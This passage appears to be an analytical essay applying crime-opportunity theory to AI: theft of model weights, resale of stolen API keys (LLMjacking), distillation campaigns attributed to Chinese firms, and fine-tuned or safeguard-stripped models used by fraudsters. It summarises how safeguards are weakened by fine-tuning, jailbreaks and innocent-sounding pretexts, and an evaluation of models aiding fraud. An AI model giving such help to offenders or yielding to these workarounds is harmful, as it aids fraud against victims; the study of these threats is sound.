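Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a theft has happened. By November 2026 an anonymous user, burner22, had put a page called *numbat* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and claimed that it held a half-trained Anthropic model. The claim is unverified and disputed. As evidence, the user pointed out that the name "numbat" appears in the leaked Claude Code files and that the uploaded data are consistent with each other. But anyone could have read the name in the leak, and a forger could make the data consistent. The page listed only the first of 772 parts, so nobody could download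 and run the model to see how it behaved. Someone considering buying stolen weights would face the same uncertainty and could lose money on a fake.

The few public cases are a biased sample because spies, unlike leakers, want their thefts to stay secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the operations they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Clarke's warning about well-guarded goods also applies, so the short list of cases could result from little interest in weights, good security or undiscovered thefts.

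It is just as hard to infer that a theft has taken place. After the unauthorised use of Mythos, a security specialist named Lindner told Fortune (2026) that if members of an online forum could get in, China must already have done so. The worry about access is reasonable, but being able to query a model is very different from having its weights, and Lindner offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled attackers go undetected for years. If someone copied a frontier model in 2025, the public might not learn of it until around the end of the decade, when the model would be long out of date.

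## Stolen API access and its resale

A thief with stolen weights has few possible buyers, but almost anyone who writes software or uses a chatbot might want cheap access to a model. Criminals have been selling such access since 2024. Their customers pay a small fee and send requests through the account of an unwitting company, which gets the bill. Security firms call this LLMjacking, from LLM (large language model) and cryptojacking, which means secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

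### From leaked key to resale service

Much of the supply comes from keys that their owners have exposed, often by publishing code that contains them. The company Truffle Security found about 12,000 working keys and passwords, not all of them for AI services, in a public archive of web pages, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*. Other keys come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a victim's browser. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a collection of such data released on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of working logins to technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

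Thieves also steal credentials for cloud accounts, which companies use to rent computers from firms such as Amazon and Google. These accounts often give access to AI models too. In several cases in 2026, the victim had never used the cloud firm's AI service, and the thief switched it on.

Dealers then check that the access works. Kirk saw sellers advertising "checkers", programs that test stolen logins automatically. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small for the victim's monitoring to detect.

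A reseller connects many working keys to one server, called a gateway. Customers send requests to the gateway with a key from the reseller, and the gateway forwards each request using a stolen key. If the owner cancels that key, the gateway switches to another. Google's analysts call these services LLM Mixers. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a wider grey market of "transfer stations", which advertise heavily on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes.

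Stealing API access and selling it have become separate trades. According to David, Google distinguishes the criminals who break in from those who run the Mixers. Pillar Security saw a similar split when it set up decoy servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The news site Techzine reported that linked groups found exposed systems, tested them and sold the access. The reseller acts as a fence. A gateway that can take any number of keys may encourage key theft, as the fake business that police ran to buy stolen cars seems to have encouraged car theft.

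### What the security companies saw

Sysdig, which sells cloud security, published the first cases in May 2024. Thieves had used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers found signs that the thieves meant to sell the access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. Four months later, its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000. By February 2026, Sysdig had also published Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), which described a marketplace called silver.inc that operated on Telegram and Discord and took payment through PayPal and in cryptocurrency.

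Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, gives charges that victims actually incurred, whereas Sysdig's 2024 figures were projections. The report draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

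In one case a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. David connects this traffic with Jet Night, a reseller that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the service left one victim with almost $1 million in charges.

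CrowdStrike (2026) described a faster burst of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a thief obtained a company's cloud credential, was at first refused access to the cloud service's AI models, and then gained wider permissions. The burst continued until the service limited the rate of requests. The requests varied in length and used several models in several regions, which suggested to CrowdStrike that many of them came from a reseller's customers. CrowdStrike did not give a final bill.

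All these firms sell protection against the thefts they describe, and Google also sells AI models and cloud accounts. They see only the cases that reach them, and a company that loses $200 seldom hires investigators, so the published losses are probably much larger than the typical loss. Nobody has published the number of victims or of keys in use, and without both nobody can calculate a theft rate as insurers do for cars. Kirk and Unit 42 each mention a loss of nearly $1 million in very similar words, so they may be describing the same victim, and Google's case could also involve that victim.

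### The reseller's margin

Kirk found access on sale at discounts that sometimes reached 70 to 90 percent of the standard subscription price. If the same discount applied to use that costs $100 at the official rate, the customer would pay $10 to $30, and a reseller who had paid the provider would lose $70 to $90. With a stolen key, the victim pays the provider, and the reseller keeps the $10 to $30, less the cost of the gateway and whatever he paid the thief. Thieves' prices for keys are not public, but a reseller has no reason to pay more than $10 to $30 for each $100 of use he expects before the owner cancels the key.

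The criminals receive very little of what the victim loses. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover a $1 million bill. Its customer numbers are unknown, but Okta, the login company Kirk works for, learned through another reseller's setup mistake that the reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. At $60 each, a service of that size would take in about $54,000 a month and need about a year and a half to collect what one victim lost. The comparison is rough because the $1 million is at official prices, which many of the customers would never have paid.

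According to Kirk, Poison Claude collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service and sold the model use they bought, so it did not need stolen keys. At discounts of 70 to 90 percent, each credit would bring in $10 to $30, so an operator like this has to open many accounts. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted over 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses.

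### Theft of a service

Someone who copies an API key gets only the use of a service for as long as the key works, whereas someone who steals a games console has an object to keep or sell. The key thief uses time on the provider's chips at the account holder's expense. This is closer to tapping a neighbour's electricity, or to cloning a mobile phone so that its owner pays for the calls, than to burglary.

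A burglar can keep a stolen console in a garage until he finds a buyer, but someone with a stolen API key can't stockpile requests. The key may stop working tomorrow, so it makes sense to use it as heavily as possible at once. This may partly explain the huge bursts of requests, and also the unlimited plans, since an extra request costs the reseller almost nothing.

The owner of a stolen key can also end the theft without getting anything back, because cancelling the key makes every copy useless. A developer cannot cancel stolen weights. However, each request on a stolen key adds to the owner's bill, while stolen weights can sit on a thief's disk without costing the developer any more money.

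Some attackers run up a victim's AI charges deliberately to cause financial harm, a practice CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting. One attacker in the Google cases created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the billing page to see how much he was costing the victim. The CRAVED attributes describe what a thief wants from an item, so they do little to explain an attacker who only wants its owner to lose money.

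Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money from the AI services. If the victim pays in full, the provider earns revenue from the theft, so it has less reason to act as guardian than if it had written off the bill.

### Why the loss stays hidden until the invoice

Providers charge by the token, and many bill at the end of each cycle. Unit 42 notes that many also set no usage limit, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict. A thief can therefore run up charges until someone checks the account. The software architect in one of Kirk's cases found out in April, when he opened a bill for $25,000. At Sysdig's first estimate of $46,000 a day, a victim who waited for a monthly invoice would owe about $1.4 million.

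CrowdStrike points out that a single request with a valid key looks legitimate, and that signs of theft appear in the pattern of use, such as a sudden rise in volume or requests to a model the company does not normally use. A large company with a fast-growing AI bill may not notice such changes.

Small customers should find them easier to spot. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month and was charged over $82,000 in 48 hours. It also mentions an app developer who noticed and acted quickly when costs jumped from about six cents a day to more than $120.

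Unlike the New Jersey warehouse, which had to start counting its camcorders, an AI provider already counts every token, including the stolen ones, so a record of the theft exists from the first request. Often the account holder does not look at it until the invoice arrives. Alerts and spending limits are meant to address this delay.

### API access on CRAVED

The table compares stolen access with the weights of a closed frontier model, from the point of view of a thief who wants to sell.

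| Attribute | API access | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | High, since the requests mix with the owner's | Low once buyers put the model to use |
| Removable | High, since a key is a line of text | Medium, since the file may run to terabytes |
| Available | High | Low |
| Valuable | Medium, and only until the owner cancels | High, but only to a few |
| Enjoyable | Medium | Low |
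| Disposable | High | Low |

Availability and ease of sale make the biggest difference. Few people have access to a frontier model's weights, but every API customer holds at least one key. Accounts that have never used AI are also targets if a thief can switch the service on. KPMG mentions a default setting in Google's cloud that could let old keys use Google's Gemini models once someone enabled the models. Developers had already exposed these keys in public for services such as maps. This fits Pease's idea of a crime harvest well, because the provider added a valuable function to keys that were already exposed, and the victims bore the cost.

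A buyer of stolen access can connect existing software to the gateway and be using the model within minutes. The reseller can also split the access into $60 portions and sell them to hundreds of people. If ease of disposal determines how much thieves take, as Clarke thought, theft of access should be far more common than theft of weights, and the public cases suggest that it is.

This is still a judgement made after the event, and only the providers have the figures for a fair test.

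### What sets the price

The official price limits what most customers will pay, but not everyone can buy at that price. Sysdig found in 2024 that buyers of stolen access included people banned by providers and people in sanctioned countries. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, services that forward customers' requests to models, and found that ten charged the official price or more. The paper does not suggest that these relays used stolen keys, but customers evidently pay for convenience or a way round a regional block, as well as for a discount.

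Uncertainty about quality lowers the price. Seven of the ten low-priced relays answered differently from the official model on questions chosen to expose cheaper substitutes, compared with two of the other ten. With so few relays, the gap could be chance. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 models sold by three similar services failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, a Gemini model scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers.

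A very low price for API access does not prove that the seller is using stolen keys, because the seller may be passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. A customer who suspects this has nobody to complain to. Zhang and colleagues investigated 17 such services and could not establish who ran 15 of them, and four have since closed.

Free alternatives hold the price down further. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn the free version of a chatbot or coding assistant into an API, 93 percent of them dating from 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. Customers with modest needs can use these projects for free, which leaves the resellers with people who want the strongest models or a large volume of use.

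Some of those customers would not think of themselves as criminals. Zhang and colleagues traced their 17 services through 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Other customers want the model for crime. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an automated hacking tool on criminal forums that runs on stolen keys. Unit 42 warns that some customers are states, which use transfer stations to train their own models on a frontier model's answers.

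## Copying a model by collecting its answers

Some customers of the resellers want millions of a model's answers to train their own model, a practice developers call distillation. A strong model, the teacher, answers many questions or works through many tasks. The developer then trains another model, the student, until it produces similar answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and put together 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to fine-tune a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams short of chips because they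 can pay for a difficult answer once and keep training on it.

Most distillation is uncontroversial, because companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an association of large AI developers, counts distillation as authorised if it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. The dispute is about developers who train rival models on a closed model's answers. OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission.

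### What the copier gets

A distiller trains a new model, the student, on the teacher's answers without taking the teacher's weights, and still needs chips for the training. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including abilities he has not discovered yet, but a distiller gets only what the teacher reveals in answering his questions. The teacher's owner can also train a student on the teacher's internal calculations, while an outside distiller has only the finished text.

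A partial copy can still be very useful because the distiller chooses which abilities to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns that concentrated on coding, tool use and long multi-step tasks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who has led the American government's accusations, concedes that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

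Anthropic also thinks that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, since distillers collect the answers they want and have little reason to collect refusals. But they can add safeguards of their own, and Anthropic gave no measurements.

### The accusations

In the February post, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported much larger figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). ThePrint reported the figure for Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the new figure for Moonshot.

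| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | September 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

DeepSeek, probably the best known of these companies, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. But the number of exchanges is a crude measure, because one may be a single line and another a long piece of programming. DeepSeek's requests were also unusually well suited to training. It asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, to grade answers, and to reword politically sensitive questions so that a reply would pass Chinese censorship.

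The February total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. It says technical records then tied the accounts to particular companies and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the training requests with those of unrelated customers. According to ThePrint, Anthropic added in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude to obtain training data.

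On 23 April, Kratsios published an American government memorandum about campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get round a model's restrictions. He named no companies in the memorandum. A day earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, the government would publish a list of those responsible and could impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

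On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*).

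The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with all six companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. It described its evidence but did not publish the records. OpenAI provided some corroboration when it told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distil its models (Defense One, 2026). The papers that Reuters found are better evidence that Chinese developers train on answers from American models, because the researchers described the work themselves. However, the papers do not support the claims about false accounts or the scale of the campaigns.

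### The replies, and how much distillation explains

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and four of the six in the September advisory did not immediately answer the Associated Press. One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied in July after Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his point that Fable 5 went on public sale on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and his joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it hard to believe that Fable 5 contributed much to K3, but in September the agencies listed 18 American models that they said Moonshot had distilled, and Xian's reply covers only one of them.

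China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports. But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and distilling an open model under a licence that allows it breaks no terms. To show a double standard, the ministry would need to point to an American company that broke a Chinese company's terms.

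It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek said it had used very little computing power to train its R1 model. The agencies called this false because, they said, R1 had learned from synthetic data produced by American models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Both sides could be partly right, since training R1 could have taken little computing power if the total leaves out what was used to train the American models.

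Reported delays at two Chinese companies after answers became harder to collect are some evidence that distillation was more than a minor convenience. In November, sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and were part of the reason Z.AI's next large model was late. But the reports rest on a few anonymous people, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) adds that new American rules on computing power threatened further delays. Z.AI also released a smaller model in the meantime, and said that a new design let it match models about three times its size. Distillation probably helped the Chinese companies a good deal, but it is unproven that it was the main cause of their progress.

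### Whether it is theft

Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", and another official called it a heist. Theft in the ordinary sense leaves the owner without something, but Anthropic still has Claude and can go on selling it.

The copier has often paid for access as well. The three agencies complained that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This may well break the subscription terms, and heavy use can cost a provider more than the fee brings in, but it is very different from using a stolen key, which leaves the key's owner with the bill.

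Providers get little help from the law. Several experts in Shen's article noted that copyright does not cover a model's output. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for companies to sue over it, and that this is why American companies have lobbied the government instead.

The case for calling this copying theft is stronger where the copier used deception or sought something that was not for sale. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities has deceived the provider, whatever it does with the answers. OpenAI has said that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. That looks more like an attempt to take a trade secret than misuse of answers OpenAI had agreed to sell.

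Providers also argue that copying gives a rival abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. This is true and may be their greatest loss, but a cheaper competitor does the same kind of damage in any industry, and nobody calls it theft unless the competitor broke a rule. Whether the copying is theft therefore still depends on the provider's terms.

Copying a model by collecting its answers is perhaps most like filming the screen in a cinema. The person filming has bought a ticket, the cinema still has the film, and the copy is worse than the original. The cinema's conditions of entry forbid filming, and so does copyright law, but AI companies have no equivalent law to rely on.

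Their position is also awkward because they trained their own models on other people's work. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for doing so without permission. The developers have generally argued that training on a text is learning, not copying. If that is right, a rival that trains on Claude's answers can make the same argument.

Anthropic can answer that the rival agreed to its terms, while an author's readers agreed to nothing. That difference is real, but it concerns contracts, and an author might reply that no AI company ever gave her the chance to set terms. The objection does not excuse false accounts, but it weakens the case for calling the copying "theft" and gives distillers a ready justification of the kind Clarke and Homel wanted preventive measures to remove.

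Most of the alleged campaigns are best described as breaches of contract carried out by deception. Opportunity theory applies to them whether or not they count as theft.

### CRAVED when the taker is also the user

For a company that wants to train its own model, the answers score high on most of the attributes:

- Concealable: a single request looks like any customer's. The finished student proves little either, since it could have picked up some of the teacher's habits from chatbot text on the public web.
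- Removable: the provider itself sends the answers out, because they are what it sells. But the copier has to ask for them one request at a time, which takes a while and leaves a record.
- Available: anyone with an account can ask questions, and companies that a provider shuts out can go through resellers.
- Valuable: the answers are worth a lot to a company with chips and engineers, and almost nothing to a burglar. They also lose value when a better teacher appears. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.
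- Enjoyable: this hardly matters to a company.
- Disposable: the company does not need to sell the answers at all.

The last entry is a problem for Clarke's view that ease of disposal determines how much thieves take. A burglar has no use for a hundred televisions, but a developer can train a model on millions of answers, so it can take far more before it needs a buyer.

The developer eventually sells a model under its own name, like a builder who steals bricks and sells houses. A rival that stole weights would have to disguise their source, but with distillation, the training process largely hides where the model came from.

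If this is right, the amount of copying should depend on the developer's training plans, the cost of each answer and the chips it has, and hardly at all on resale prices. Anthropic's account of MiniMax is consistent with this, since it says the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's published product plans. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only one campaign and Anthropic chose which details to publish.

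Clarke's view still holds for the people who supply the access. A reseller with stolen keys or false accounts has to find customers, and a developer that wants millions of answers is a very good customer. Shutting down the resellers would cut off one of the developer's sources. It would not remove a market the way shutting down a dealer in stolen goods does, because the developer is the final user and can open accounts itself.

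There are also far fewer offenders. Clarke was explaining the combined choices of thousands of burglars and car thieves, none of whom affects the total much. The American agencies named six companies, and any one of them can change the total. Anthropic attributed about nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba over three months as it had attributed in February to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together.

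## Fine-tuning services and modified models as tools for misuse

Unlike distillers, who want a model's answers, malicious fine-tuning customers want a modified model that will do what the original refuses to do. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so a provider that sells fine-tuning may be helping these customers get around its own rules.

### A service that few people would steal

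A fine-tuning service gives a thief little to steal. The provider normally keeps the modified weights, so someone who breaks into a law firm's account can only use a model that writes like the firm. The training examples may be worth more because they can contain letters to clients, but those letters are also on the firm's own computers. The more likely offender is the customer, who pays for the service or uses a resold key, then uses the modified model against someone else.

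This makes the service mostly a crime facilitator. Clarke and Newman, in their *Introduction* to a book on designing crime out of products, make the same distinction for ordinary goods: guns and spray-paint cans are tools, while cash, cars and jewellery are targets. CRAVED describes targets, and only its "available" attribute applies unchanged to a fine-tuning service, since the offender must be able to open an account and pay.

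Removability no longer applies, because nothing leaves the provider's computers. Enjoyment hardly matters to a fraudster, though it may to someone who wants the altered model for sexual role-play. Value depends on what the crime brings in rather than on the price of the item. Concealment depends on whether anyone can connect the altered model's output with the person who ordered it, rather than on hiding an object. Disposability almost reverses, because the user of a tool wants to be able to abandon it without leading the police to him, as robbers abandon a getaway car, whereas a burglar wants goods he can sell.

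### What matters in a tool

Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped*, argue that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the necessary resources. A tool is therefore useful to an offender if it supplies something they lack. A fraudster who writes poor English may gain a lot from a model that drafts his letters, while one with a stock of proven scripts gains little.

Five things should affect the choice of tool: its usefulness, its cost, the skill it takes, how easily someone can trace it to the user, and whether the provider can withdraw it. The first four fit the aims of situational prevention, since usefulness is a reward, cost and skill are effort, and traceability is a risk. Withdrawal is less familiar, since the maker of a stolen television in the 1990s, for example, could not switch it off.

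These are judgements for an offender who wants help with fraud or malware:

| Attribute | Model altered through a provider's service | Modified model on the offender's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | High if the safeguards give way | Medium, since the model is usually weaker |
| Cost | Fees for training and for every request | Nothing for the model, but he needs the hardware |
| Skill needed | Medium | Low if someone else has modified it |
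| Traceable to the user | Yes, through account, payment and requests | Hardly |
| Provider can withdraw it | Yes, at once | No |

The provider of a fine-tuning service receives the customer's examples before training and can refuse the job, though how well such screening works is a separate question. It also sees every later request to the altered model and can delete the model or close the account. It can also change the service to hinder misuse while keeping it usable for everyone else. The POP Center lists similar measures against drug dealers who did business on public telephones in American cities. Blocking incoming calls, or allowing only emergency or operator-assisted calls at night, still let most people call home.

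*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as "unmonitorable" and beyond the control of any single developer. A developer indeed cannot monitor or control a model on a stranger's computer, but the crime itself can still leave traces. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that the victim's security software may detect an attack whichever model helped to prepare it. Offenders who use open-weight models also give up some quality, since most hobbyists' computers cannot run the best of them, which are several months behind closed models.

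### Counting modified models

Most users of modified models do not need a fine-tuning service, because other people have already modified models and published them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper machines, so deleting an original achieves little. Even when copies are removed, others may remain. One account that had published 936 of them is no longer on Hugging Face, but versions of those copies survive elsewhere. However, three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, while at least 1,055 accounts produced originals, so acting against a few copiers would affect more of the supply than acting against a few producers.

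Modifying a model now takes less skill as well. A free tool automated the work in November 2025, and the number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. New applications that use the models had already been increasing, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This increase coincided with simpler ways of installing a model at home, which suggests that convenience mattered more to users than the number of models on offer. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications it found as openly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the applications and did not check the results by hand, so these proportions are approximate.

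Download counts for models without safeguards are high, but they include ordinary use. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), from a company that sells security monitoring, lists 6,644 models whose publishers described them with words such as "uncensored". People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026, an average of about 3,300 each. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards, of which 25 had passed a million downloads. The most popular, with over 19 million, was an early Mistral model that never had safeguards, and its total includes downloads by people who wanted a free general-purpose model.

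Download counts also do not measure how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, even one that only checks a file without fetching it. It does not remove repeat requests by the same user, so a server that fetches a model each time it restarts adds to the total each time. The count can also understate use, because someone may download a model once, use it for years and pass copies to friends.

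Above all, the count does not show what people do with the models. Sales figures for spray paint have the same limitation, since most of the paint is never used for graffiti on trains.

### How much help they give a fraudster

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute directly tested how useful AI models are to offenders. With help from police and policy specialists, they chose three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive to get money out of staff, and identity theft. For each crime they wrote fixed series of twelve requests, two for each stage from planning to scaling up. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and another gave an innocent reason, such as a talk on security. They also varied the offender's technical skill and tried some simple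 jailbreaks.

The researchers put these requests to fourteen models and obtained 20,088 evaluations. The models included several Claude versions, two from OpenAI, two of xAI's Grok models and three ordinary Mistral models. The other two were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Another model, which the researchers had compared with human experts, scored each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether an offender could use the answer straight away, and the second whether it went beyond what a web search would turn up.

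Most answers were of little use. On the first scale, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6 percent scored 4 or more, meaning ready-to-use material. For the two modified models, 22.5 percent of answers scored 4 or more. The modified Meta model had the highest predicted score, 3.26 when the requests sounded innocent, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has only 8 billion weights, so it led because it was more willing to answer, not because it was more capable. It kept some of its caution. In one reply, a modified model supplied material for a fake dating profile and advised the user to be "authentic and honest".

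The result is less clear on the second scale, where an ordinary Mistral model scored highest at 3.11, ahead of the modified Meta model at 2.85. Innocent wording raised every model's scores, by 0.86 on average on the first scale, so an offender can get some extra help from an ordinary model by lying about his purpose. The offender's supposed technical skill made little difference.

Mai and colleagues did not test either modified model alongside its unmodified original. The closest match was a later version of the Mistral model. The modified models' advantage could therefore come partly from which models people chose to modify, although the gap is so large that removing the safeguards was probably the main cause. The study covered only text, used simple attempts to evade refusals, and did not compare the answers with what a person could find by searching. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,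 and current ones could give much better help if their safeguards failed. A high mark means that a fraudster could use the answer, but does not show that victims would fall for it.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some criminals pay for chatbots advertised as unrestricted. One early study, *Malla* (2024), covered 212 such services and traced them to eight underlying models, some without safeguards. Sellers have since reused the best-known name, WormGPT, many times. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the original's creator shut it down in August 2023, and the current services with that name share no code with it.

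Most services on sale appear to be mainstream models under another name. The clearest case is Xanthorox, whose seller charged $300 a month for what he called a private AI on his own machines. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts it identified. Customers who wanted privacy had been sending their requests to Google, where use of the model was well monitored. Resellers of stolen API access sometimes mislead customers in a similar way, by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one.

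In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe Xanthorox as a fine-tuned Gemini. They list fine-tuning, along with jailbreaks and hidden instructions, among the ways sellers unlock commercial models. This is some evidence that criminals use fine-tuning as a tool, but the researchers were looking at the service from outside and inferring how it works.

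Ciancaglini and Sancho also say that none of the unrestricted models people can run at home is as powerful as a service like this. The buyer of a resold model gets a more capable model, but the provider can cut off access. The same trade-off applies to malware that gets code from a commercial model while it runs, because it stops working once the provider cancels its key. Researchers at New York University built a prototype that avoids this by downloading its own model, but the download exceeds 10 gigabytes, which a victim's security staff are likely to notice.

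Other services do run modified open-weight models. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and found 52 that used models without safeguards, for purposes ranging from erotic role-play to hacking. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, experienced members were showing newcomers how to build their own substitutes for the paid chatbots. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that forum users say they run models themselves to escape moderation and account bans, and to keep their work private. These reasons correspond to the last two rows of the table above.

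Security companies disagree about how common customised criminal models are. ThreatDown concluded in 2026 that criminals mostly rent their AI, and SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* calls custom-trained criminal models rare. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), however, describes customised models for local use as widely available in the first half of that year. Both accounts could be right, because investigators can subscribe to a criminal service and work out which model it uses, but they can't do this when a criminal runs a model at home and sells nothing. The evidence that criminals use resold mainstream models is therefore good for services on sale and weak for private use.

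### Reported cybercrime after ChatGPT

If these tools matter, cybercrime should rise when they become available. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looked for a rise after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using data from two public reporting sites. AbuseIPDB provided 464 million reports of internet addresses that send spam or attack other computers, from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse provided 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, from January 2021 to October 2023.

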